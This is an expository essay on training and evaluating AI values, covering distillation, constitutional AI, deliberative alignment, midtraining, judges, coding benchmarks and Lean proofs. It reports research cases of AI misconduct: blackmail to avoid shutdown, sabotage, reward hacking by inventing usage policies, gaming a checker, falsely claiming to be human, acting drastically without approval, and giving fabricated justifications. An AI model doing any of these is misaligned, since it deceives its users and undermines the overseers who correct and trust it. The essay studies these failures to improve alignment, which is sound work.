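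One would expect this from the loss. Thousands of demonstrations open with an overview, so learning to do the same lowers the loss on all of them. A particular fact may appear in only one demonstration, and if the model doesn't already know it, the model can lower the loss only by memorising it or by becoming more willing to make such claims without knowing whether they are true. Gudibande and colleagues therefore warned that imitating a more knowledgeable model can teach a weaker one to guess.

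Imitation did work when it was narrow. Training on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT raised the larger model's score from 20 to 27. The test accepts only exact matches, which may explain part of this difference. A model trained on long conversations could lose marks for wordy answers, while one trained on short answers would learn the expected form. Even so, the crowdworkers' ratings clearly show that people accepted answers that looked right.

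### What later demonstrations achieved

The old result is a poor guide to what imitation can do now. In 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed that small models could learn to reason well by training on the written reasoning of its R1 model. Training a weaker model (the student) on a stronger one's outputs is called distillation. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 4 billion parameters on 448,000 responses from gpt-oss-120b. The student scored 88.5 on the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition, and 68.4 on GPQA-Diamond, ahead of some models with 32 billion parameters.

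Student models are more capable than they were in 2023, and the demonstrations they train on now include reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compared demonstrations with and without reasoning on Llama-3.2-3B. Training on questions and answers alone raised the model's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, from 0.8% to 3.4%. Training on reasoning from three commercial models raised it to between 52% and 55%. The model probably scored below 1% at first because it rarely gave answers in the expected form, so not all of this gain is new ability. On the harder MATH benchmark, the model scored 11.3% after training on questions and answers alone and between 12.1% and 16.3% after training on reasoning, a much smaller difference.

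Training on demonstrated reasoning can improve a model's accuracy even when the reasoning reaches the wrong answer. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems. They trained some models on only the 22,222 correct solutions and others on the 25,778 incorrect ones. On maths benchmarks, the models trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct solutions. Training on incorrect solutions also raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on the training problems by 21.5 points to 34.6%, even though all the demonstrated answers to those problems were wrong, compared with 36.4% after training on correct solutions.

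This is compatible with Zhu and Kang's finding that wrong answer keys do serious harm in reinforcement learning, where the whole reward depends on the final answer. Here the average demonstration has about 1,300 tokens and the wrong answer takes up only a few of them, so most of the loss comes from the steps, many of which are presumably sound. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) cites earlier work in which shuffling or deleting steps did more damage than wrong final answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation mainly teaches models to organise what they already know into step-by-step reasoning. In support, they found that models improved about as much when trained only on problems they could already solve.

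Distillation can copy the form of good reasoning without its accuracy. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) used a judge with the answer key to audit a distilled medical model. The model got more final answers right, but the share of reasoning steps with factual errors rose by 15.6 to 20.4 percentage points in most types of step. Many of the faulty steps named the right kind of disease but overstated an association or wrongly ruled something out. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) describes a distilled model that had not reliably learned to correct itself. It wrote "Wait..." as if reconsidering, then kept its first guess.

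### Separating a value from a surface feature

The *Deep Value Benchmark* tests whether a model follows a value or a surface feature when both fit a set of examples equally well. It pairs the two in the examples and separates them in the test. In one set of examples, a user repeatedly chooses a formal AI agent that avoids harm over an informal one that is fair. The model must then predict whether the same user would choose an informal agent that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair.

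Nine models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B, picked the option that matched the value only 30% of the time on average. Every model scored below 50%, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Changing the number of examples between 5, 20 and 40 made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason first lowered the rate to 25%, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. Telling them explicitly to follow the value raised the rate only to 33%.

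All the examples were in the prompt, and the researchers didn't change any model's weights. The benchmark therefore measures which rule an already trained model tends to infer from a few examples, not what it would learn from fine-tuning on thousands. Ashkinaze and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for the tendencies that models bring from their earlier training, and leave fine-tuning to later work. This experiment can't show whether models bring the same tendencies to fine-tuning, but if they do, demonstrations of good behaviour could teach them a tone of voice instead of a value.

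The 30% is also not clearly a failure, since both rules explain the user's choices perfectly and many people do choose products for their style. The researchers checked with human participants that the options expressed the intended values, but they told the participants which values to look for. The checks therefore did not measure how often people who saw only the examples would follow the value. The result with explicit instructions is harder to excuse, because the instructions leave no doubt about which kind of rule to use. Models matched values to options accurately when the researchers named the values, so the difficulty seems to be working out which value the user holds.

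A developer who writes the demonstrations can make sure that the preferred agent isn't always the formal one. If some of the preferred agents are informal, a model that has learned to choose the formal agent gives those demonstrations a low probability, and its loss rises. This works only for features the developer thinks of.

### Teaching Claude why

The most detailed evidence on demonstrations of good conduct comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. Its *Agentic misalignment* placed models from several developers in fictional scenarios where they could reach their goal only by doing something harmful. In the best-known scenario, a model about to be shut down can blackmail an engineer. *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

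In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this mostly by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it took the harmful action in three scenarios: blackmailing someone, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They began with demonstrations similar to these test scenarios. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically. A judge then kept only the responses in which the AI did not do so.

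These demonstrations all showed the right action in a very similar situation, but they reduced the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then had Claude write new responses with additional instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The AI in the new demonstrations still refused, but more often discussed why.

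| Demonstrations | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios close to the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with reasoning about values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The demonstrations in the last row are quite different from the test. In them, a user facing a dilemma asks for advice, and the AI has no tools and no goal of its own to protect. In one example, a security engineer at a power company asks how much of the grid an automated system should be able to disconnect without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, explains why the operators and managers should decide, and suggests faster responses for small, reversible measures.

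Training on this small dataset produced the same test score as training on a set of near-test scenarios 28 times its size. The model trained on the small dataset also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of misconduct. That result matters more than the equal test scores, because a developer can always lower a test score by training on similar scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them.

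The improvement depended heavily on how the advice was written. In the last step of preparing the dataset, Claude rewrote each response with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in its context. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, hardly better than with no training, so the subject of the conversations can't explain the improvement.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, none of which were about the test scenarios. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

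### Did the model learn reasons or a richer pattern?

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. If so, the model learned why blackmail is wrong and applied that reason in a new setting. This would explain how advice to a power company's engineer could affect what an AI does when it faces shutdown.

But training rewards the model for making an explanation's words more probable, as it does with any other text. A simpler reading is that explanations reduce the number of rules that fit the demonstrations. In one of the plain refusals, an AI that assesses damaged boats has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It writes mostly about vessel safety, then declines. A model could reproduce much of this by learning to concentrate on the job, but that wouldn't be enough to reproduce a response that discusses falsified records,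 honesty and human oversight. To predict those words, it has to learn a pattern that connects temptation with weighing obligations and then behaving well, and this pattern also fits the test.

Other evidence shows that a model can write about values without acting on them. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o often mentioned values such as achievement and power in its reasoning but didn't express them in its reply. Values such as security carried over to the reply more often. Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap in their own models between answers about what Claude believes and answers about what the models themselves believe. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

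However, the advice training did change the model's actions in a setting with tools, which the demonstrations lacked, so whatever the model learned was general enough to carry over. But the richer pattern is enough to explain these results, so they can't show that the model grasped the reasons. One way to tell these explanations apart would be to pair each refusal with the reasons from a different scenario. If the mismatched reasons reduced harmful actions nearly as much as the right ones, their content would hardly matter. Another would be to use scenarios where the responsible action doesn't look cautious, such as one where a drastic step is properly authorised and delay would hurt people.

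The difference matters most in situations that don't resemble an ethical dilemma. Anthropic reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But it later published case studies in which frontier models altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript in other simulated workplaces.

The effects of demonstrations also have to last through later training. After fine-tuning, Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to target harmlessness, and the models that started out better behaved stayed ahead. The effects were weaker in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, which trained small Qwen models on demonstrations of honest persuasion and then rewarded them only for changing a listener's beliefs. The models soon returned to misleading tactics, although those trained on GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations remained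 somewhat better behaved than models without them. The reward explains much of the contrast, since the harmlessness reward reinforced the demonstrated behaviour and the persuasion reward encouraged models to abandon it.

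## Training and judging a model against a written constitution

A model trained on demonstrations has to infer the rule behind them, while a constitution states it. But developers can't run a constitution on an answer as they would run a test on a program. A judge has to decide which parts of the document apply and whether the answer fits them, and AI developers usually use a language model for this. A rubric for one prompt can include a criterion as specific as whether the answer recommends about 150 mEq. Because a constitution has to cover every conversation, it describes broader qualities, such as honesty or care, which leave the judge much more to interpret.

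### Picking the answer that better fits a principle

Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced this kind of training in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers, so they wrote 16 short principles and used them in two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers gave harmful requests to a model trained only to be helpful, then told it to point out what was harmful in its answer and rewrite it. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model recommended an app, criticised this as an invasion of privacy, and then advised against the hack. The researchers collected four rounds of rewriting per prompt and fine-tuned a new model on the results. The principles shaped the rewritten answers, but the loss measured only how well the new model predicted those answers.

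The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. With large models, skipping the criticism made little difference. Apparently, the model had already learned what a harmless answer looks like, and an instruction to write one mattered more than correct reasons.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model, the judge, received both answers and one randomly chosen principle, and picked the answer that fitted the principle better. One principle has the judge choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". This is a pure case of grading by resemblance, because the judge compares each answer with what it has learned about how such a person talks. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these choices and 135,296 human choices about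 helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers found the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human labels. But with too much training, the models added stock phrases to most of their answers to harmful prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model firmly rejected the idea, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." A kind person might write this to someone in distress, but here it only makes the answer sound like a kind person's writing.

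Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by rewording some principles to discourage overreaction and by making the judge's probabilities less extreme. When the judge reasoned before choosing, it usually put nearly all its probability on one answer. Limiting that probability to between 40% and 60% gave better results, probably because a slightly kinder-sounding answer no longer received a much higher reward.

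### Rewarding answers that reason from the rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) teaches a model the text of its safety rules, whereas constitutional AI uses its principles only to help produce training data and doesn't require the final model to learn them. OpenAI gave a reasoning model a prompt and the relevant safety rules, and had it reason about the rules before answering. A judge with access to the rules scored the results, and OpenAI kept the good ones. It then deleted the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned a model on the reasoning and answers, so the model had to recall the rules on its own. The same judge then supplied the reward in reinforcement learning by comparing new answers with the rules.

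In one example, a user asks in code how a porn site can take payments that police can't trace. OpenAI's o1 decodes the request, recalls that it must not help people break the law, and refuses. On public benchmarks, o1 balanced resisting such tricks with answering harmless requests better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time. Simply refusing more often couldn't have produced this result.

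A judge may still reward an answer for citing a rule that doesn't exist. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama-3.1-8B against a small reasoning judge. The trained model learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. This is how it reached the win rate of about 90% in creative writing mentioned earlier, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The researchers had already added a rule to their judging prompt to guard against manipulative answers.

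Their judging prompt contained general rules about following instructions, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, but no usage policy that a judge could check the invented one against. A judge with the full constitution could check whether a cited rule exists, which should make this trick harder. This would help less against an answer that quotes a real rule and misapplies it, and a long constitution contains many rules that could be misused this way.

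*On Deliberative Alignment* objects more broadly that the model in effect judges its own outputs during training, so an early misunderstanding of the rules can reinforce itself. People evaluate the results only after training, and catch only the mistakes they can recognise. The essay therefore considers the method excellent for a model that has good aims but sometimes misapplies written rules, but dangerous as the main way of giving a model good aims.

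### Training on documents that explain the constitution

Midtraining comes between a model's initial training on huge amounts of text and its fine-tuning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used this stage to train models on synthetic documents that discuss a constitution and the reasons for it. This stage needs no judge, because the loss compares the model's predictions with the text of the documents. The aim is to influence which rule the model later infers from demonstrations that fit several rules. The *Deep Value Benchmark* exploits the same ambiguity.

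The researchers first tested this with two constitutions that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One reason was that good things should be affordable, and the other was a liking for American culture. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents about each constitution, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

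The two models then behaved differently on subjects unrelated to cheese. The first consistently preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the demonstrations were identical, the difference must have come from the documents. But the cheese conversations also contributed, because models trained on the documents with only general instruction training showed the values less strongly.

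Li and colleagues then tested the method on scenarios similar to Anthropic's blackmail test, in which a company's email agent can avoid being replaced by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The constitution for this experiment explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, without tools or emails. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions.

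| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is the researchers' baseline for deliberative alignment, but it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows fine-tuning in OpenAI's method. The benefit of the documents was 43 percentage points on the older model but only 7 on the newer one.

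On Qwen3-32B, the baseline caught up when given more fine-tuning data, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. The documents may therefore help this model learn faster without making it behave better in the end, but both methods scored too close to perfect on this test to tell. When first trained on the documents, Qwen3-32B needed about a tenth as many fine-tuning examples with reasoning to reach the same result, and Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth. These figures exclude the 41 million tokens of documents.

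### Reasons or more rules?

Some developers rely mostly on explicit rules, while others try to explain the values behind them. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches using three constitutions that shared five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third, about as long as the second, split each rule into many subrules. Adding either reasons or subrules reduced harmful actions.

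The reasons had a clearer advantage against one particular failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action.

| Constitution | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This failure resembles the invented usage policy but is more dangerous, because the model can sound principled while doing harm. Such a reading is harder to defend when the text gives the reason for a rule. For example, a rule to protect the company's interests could seem to justify leaking a rival manager's secrets, but not if the text explains that the rule exists to keep the model from acting on its own authority.

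A model can also learn to describe its values before it learns to act on them. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a similar experiment with Gemini 3 Flash. Early versions trained on documents could list the intended traits when asked about important principles, but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Fine-tuning on demonstrations taught the list less effectively but improved behaviour on all the safety tests.

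The demonstrations caused a different problem. To teach "appropriate agency", the researchers collected examples in which the model asks for clarification when a request is unclear. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable on its own, so a judge that compared each one with the list of traits would have passed them all. The team found such patterns only by having a language model read large batches of examples and look for what they had in common.

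Training a model on documents about good behaviour doesn't always make it behave better. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test on three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 stories and articles about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three were then trained in reasoning, without any safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the stories, the copy trained on good behaviour did best and the copy trained on bad behaviour did worst, as expected. In realistic tests of AI agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly. In conversation, both copies trained on the stories did at least as well as the third, and on one benchmark the copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour.

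This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that documents needed matching demonstrations to have their full effect. OpenAI's models had no such demonstrations, and their documents described how AIs behaved rather than explaining a constitution. OpenAI's result suggests that reading about good AIs has little effect by itself once a model has gone through a lot of other training.

### How closely models follow their constitutions

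When a developer publishes a constitution, others can test whether its models follow it. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed in *SpecEval* that, at a minimum, a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own document when another copy of that model is the judge. They wrote 20 prompts for each statement in documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's models met this standard 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%.

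These figures measure consistency, and a low score could result from a badly behaved model, a poor judge or a badly written document. Under one of OpenAI's statements, models should help prevent imminent harm but avoid advice that could injure someone if followed improperly. They should instead admit their lack of training and give only generic advice. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them as non-compliant, although CPR is what would prevent the harm. If a developer used that verdict as a reward, the model would learn to give a disclaimer instead of CPR instructions to someone whose friend has stopped breathing.

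Arguably, the judges read the statement correctly and its wording was at fault. Most tests of adherence can't reveal this because they assume the document is correct. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) examines the document itself for statements that require incompatible behaviour. When two statements conflict, a model must break one of them, and the judge's verdict depends on which one the test targets.

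A larger and more demanding audit, *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026), split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. An AI auditor then tried to make each model violate them over many turns, often with simulated tools, and the researchers checked suspicious transcripts against the document again to confirm violations. Long conversations matter because some failures, such as giving in when a user pushes back, can't occur in a single reply.

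| Document | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude Sonnet 4: 15.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 2.0% |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | GPT-4o: 11.7% | GPT-5.2, medium reasoning: 3.6% |

The improvement is large, but it is unclear how much came from training on the documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already reached 7.3%, apparently without the special constitutional training that later Claude models received. The newer models may also be better at recognising a test. The rates depend on how the auditor searches, too. A second method, which looked for single prompts that reliably trigger a given fault, found many invented figures and citations in the Claude models that the first method missed.

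Several remaining failures involved conflicting instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, playing a human customer service agent at a company's request, repeatedly told a user that it was a real person. Under Anthropic's constitution, a model should generally follow such companies' instructions, but must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. In another scenario, the model, while monitoring a network, mistook a routine nightly backup for an attack. After three minutes without a reply from its supervisors, it cut off 2,400 clients. It presumably meant to protect them, but the constitution advises against drastic action without approval.

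In a 2026 experiment, a model with 120 billion parameters that was midtrained on documents about Anthropic's constitution blackmailed people 17 to 19 percentage points less often than a control. The difference persisted after both fine-tuning and further training on unrelated maths problems. The model was also better at first at resisting a user's pressure and resolving conflicts between values, but those gains disappeared after fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that documents can teach a model default behaviour more easily than the ability to maintain it when someone pushes back.

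### What would the real thing be?

The force that water and air exert on the bottom of a pool doesn't depend on the number in the answer key. It is harder to identify what a grade for honesty or kindness should correspond to, and without knowing that, it is hard to tell what a check would test.

The constitution itself could be the standard. This works for matters that a developer is entitled to decide, such as OpenAI's rule that refusals should normally take one sentence, which anyone can check by counting. But it doesn't work for the CPR case. Ahmed and colleagues could call those verdicts misleading only by comparing them with the statement's purpose, which is to keep people from getting hurt. If a document can be wrong about how to achieve its purpose, complying with it isn't the same as having the value it describes.

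A more promising answer is that a value is a disposition to act in certain ways across many situations. People learn little about a friend's honesty from hearing the friend praise honesty, or from watching when telling the truth is easy. They learn more when the friend would gain by lying and has no script to follow. Similarly, checking a model's values would mean observing how it behaves in new situations where acting on them requires giving something up. Li and colleagues' email test comes close to this, because it looks nothing like the conversations used for fine-tuning and the model has to accept its own replacement to pass.

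The situation has to require the model to give something up, because otherwise two very different models can behave identically. In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one reader worried that a model which already understands its position might learn only which traits its developers want it to display, and play along. One of the researchers replied that the method normally comes before a model has learned that it is an AI assistant, though the email experiments were an exception because they started from finished chat models. A model that plays along would also pass this kind of test if it recognised it as a test, because it wouldn't really be giving anything up.

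The main objection to this answer is that a judge with the same document usually grades the new behaviour too. Suppose the judge used in training rewards disclaimers over CPR instructions. An auditor then tests the trained model on a hundred new emergencies, and it responds to each with a disclaimer. If the auditor's judge interprets the statement the same way, it will report perfect adherence. The audit tests whether the behaviour carries over to new situations, but not whether the judge applied the statement in line with its purpose.

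This objection is weaker when the test produces an event that needs little interpretation. The agent either sent the blackmail email or didn't. In some of OpenAI's tests, the coding task is impossible, so a program that passes must have cheated. Arithmetic can also expose dishonesty without a judge having to decide what honesty means. When a prompt required the conclusion that someone should save $154.47 a month, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly calculated $132.42, then gave the required figure with an invented justification.

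Even a record of what a model did can mislead. Some of Google DeepMind's training data contained no examples of tool use, and models trained on it became worse at using tools. If the harmful act in a test requires a tool, such a model's failure to carry it out looks like a refusal on principle. Developers therefore also need to know whether the model could have carried out the act.

For qualities that leave no such record, it helps to judge a model by a document it wasn't trained on. *Side Effects of Character Training* tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained on one of 11 short constitutions, against all 11. Training raised a model's score on its own constitution by an average of 156 points, on a scale where 400 points is a factor of ten. But the model trained to be sarcastic also gained 140 points on a constitution that describes a misaligned AI, which tests of sarcasm alone would not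 have shown. The model trained on that constitution gained 115.

The same study shows how hard it is to remove the circularity. It had no correct labels, so language models did all the judging, and the scoring gave more weight to judges that scored well on the same constitution. The researchers concede that this weighting makes little sense for misalignment, since a misaligned model may not be a good judge of anything. The weighting is more reasonable for kindness, but models that share a mistaken idea of kindness would still rate one another highly.

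Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should publish how they make their models follow a constitution and how well the models do. Readers need the first to interpret the second. A 98% adherence rate from the judge that supplied the training reward mostly shows that training worked. The same rate would be much better evidence that the model has the intended value if it came from people who never saw the constitution and judged only what happened to those affected.

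## What tests, proofs and expert inspection catch, and what they miss

Code and mathematics allow more direct checks than kindness does. A computer can run a program or verify a proof, and an expert can try to use a chart or a report for its intended purpose. These checks catch many errors that a judge would miss. But each covers only part of what matters, and people usually accept the rest because it resembles work that proved sound in the past.

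### Running a program against tests

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected output. Suppose a program should find the largest number in a list, and the tests check that it returns 8 for [3, 8, 5] and 7 for [7]. A faulty program starts with 0 as the largest number so far and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one. It passes both tests, but for [−4, −1] it returns 0, which isn't in the list.

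Passing the tests shows only that the program works on the inputs tested. For all other inputs, people assume it will behave as it did on similar ones. Trying every input is rarely possible, since even a list of three 32-bit integers has 2⁹⁶ possible values, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

Early coding benchmarks had too few tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 80 times as many tests. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes, by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. Many programs that had passed the original tests failed on inputs those tests didn't cover.

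Adding tests doesn't remove all the errors, because an expected output is also a reference answer and can be wrong or too narrow. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared the original tests of MBPP, another set of short Python problems, with an extended set. The original tests had accepted 15.3% of the programs that the extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of that 15.3% were wrong. A correct program can fail when a test covers something the problem didn't specify. For example, the problem above doesn't define what the program should return for an empty list, so a test that expects a particular error message would reject some reasonable programs.

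The gaps in MBPP's tests were concentrated in a few problems. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrong acceptances, so developers may be able to improve a benchmark substantially without rewriting all of it.

A program can also pass the tests without serving the purpose of the task. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark by Helff and colleagues (2026) in which a model must find a rule that explains how some examples are labelled. The checker tests only whether the answer gives each example the right label. After reinforcement learning, some models listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. These answers passed because the labels were correct, even though they gave no general rule.

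### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Newer benchmarks use real software. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. Each fix comes from a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) that the project's maintainers merged into the main version and that also changed the project's tests. A model receives a description of the problem and writes its own fix, called a patch, which must pass the tests.

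These tests can bring back grading by resemblance. OpenAI points out that they can be too strict, because developers wrote them to validate one specific change. If the original fix introduced a new function, a test might call that function by name, even though the problem description never mentioned the name. An equally good fix without a function of that name would then fail.

Incorrect patches can also pass benchmark tests. Adding tests helps only if the new tests are correct, and writing correct tests is hard to automate. Gupta and Joshi report that when language models wrote tests to fill gaps in the existing ones, 61.9% of the attempts were defective and rejected the known correct patch.

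In a 2026 experiment, four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged all 47. Maintainers' decisions are therefore partly a matter of opinion, and the researchers divided each model's score by 68% to allow for this. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 50%.

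Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. The maintainers also reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only one of them.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other parts of the program, which the tests should ideally have caught. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Rejecting code for unusual style is also partly grading by resemblance, but it has a practical purpose because other people will have to read and change the code. Most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which a benchmark that only runs tests can't measure.

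The experiment shows that a 60% score on such a benchmark doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of a project's issues. These models might still be capable of writing acceptable patches. They had one attempt each, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and newer models may do better.

### Verifying a proof

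A mathematical proof can cover every case at once. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a mathematician writes a theorem and its proof in code. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and previously checked theorems, regardless of how the proof reads.

Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) includes a screenshot of an unfinished proof that no fraction squared equals 2. One line is meant to show that the numerator and denominator of a fraction in lowest terms share no factor. This is true, and a human reader would probably accept it, but Lean marks the line as an error because the code there doesn't prove it.

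Once Lean accepts a proof, people still have to check that the formal statement expresses what they meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that a program finds the largest number in a list, and formalises this as "the result is at least as large as every number in the list". A program that adds up the absolute values of all the numbers satisfies this for every list, but for [3, 8, 5] it returns 16. The proof would be valid, but the program would still be wrong, because the statement doesn't require the result to be in the list.

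Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example from number theory. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well formed.

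That mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof still succeeds. In the extreme case, the statement is vacuous. "Every natural number below zero is prime" is true because no natural number is below zero, so Lean would accept a proof of it.

Such errors are common in the benchmarks that measure how well AI systems prove theorems. Gupta and Joshi cite Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), who audited five of these benchmarks and reported 4,833 findings. These included vacuous statements and loopholes in the benchmark software, which raise scores, and statements that are impossible to prove, which lower them. The auditors had mechanical proof for 398 of the findings, or about 8%, so the rest probably depend more on judgement. Even so, 398 proven defects is a lot for benchmarks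 whose main attraction is that a computer checks the answers.

Automatic translation into Lean brings the same risk. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. Lean shouldn't accept a proof of a false statement, so the system presumably accepted most of the other 15.5% because their translations didn't match the original questions.

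People can often find these errors by reading the statement, which may be only a few lines long. For the public Lean leaderboard, people carefully review each new problem before it joins the benchmark, and a program checks the solutions.

Reading the statement is much harder when it depends on many new definitions. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, contains definitions that experts have checked, but it doesn't cover everything. One statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, before any attempt at a proof. Axiom, an AI company, announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means. According to the Xena post, its writer hadn't met anyone as of November 2026 who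 claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

The post argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for many mistakes, because omitting or misdefining a group in the list would usually make the theorem false. A proof gives less protection against mistakes that make the theorem weaker than intended, since it doesn't reveal them.

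Lean itself can have faults. In August 2026, one of its developers described a soundness bug in the kernel, an error that could let it accept an invalid proof. But such bugs are a much smaller worry than badly written theorem statements, because every theorem relies on the same kernel and one fix covers them all, while each new statement can be wrong in its own way.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

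On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Proofs and Prompts, the company's models worked on each result for three hours on average. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

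Grading by resemblance would miss a sign error, for example, because changing a plus to a minus leaves a proof's structure, notation and tone untouched. Lean would reject the faulty step if someone had written the argument in Lean.

According to Xena, none of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code, though about 45% of the 722 manuscripts did. The withdrawals therefore don't show that Lean missed a mistake. They also aren't much evidence that the papers with code are safer, because all three go back to one error, and a randomly chosen manuscript had about a 55% chance of having no code. The case for trusting the formal proofs rests instead on how Lean works.

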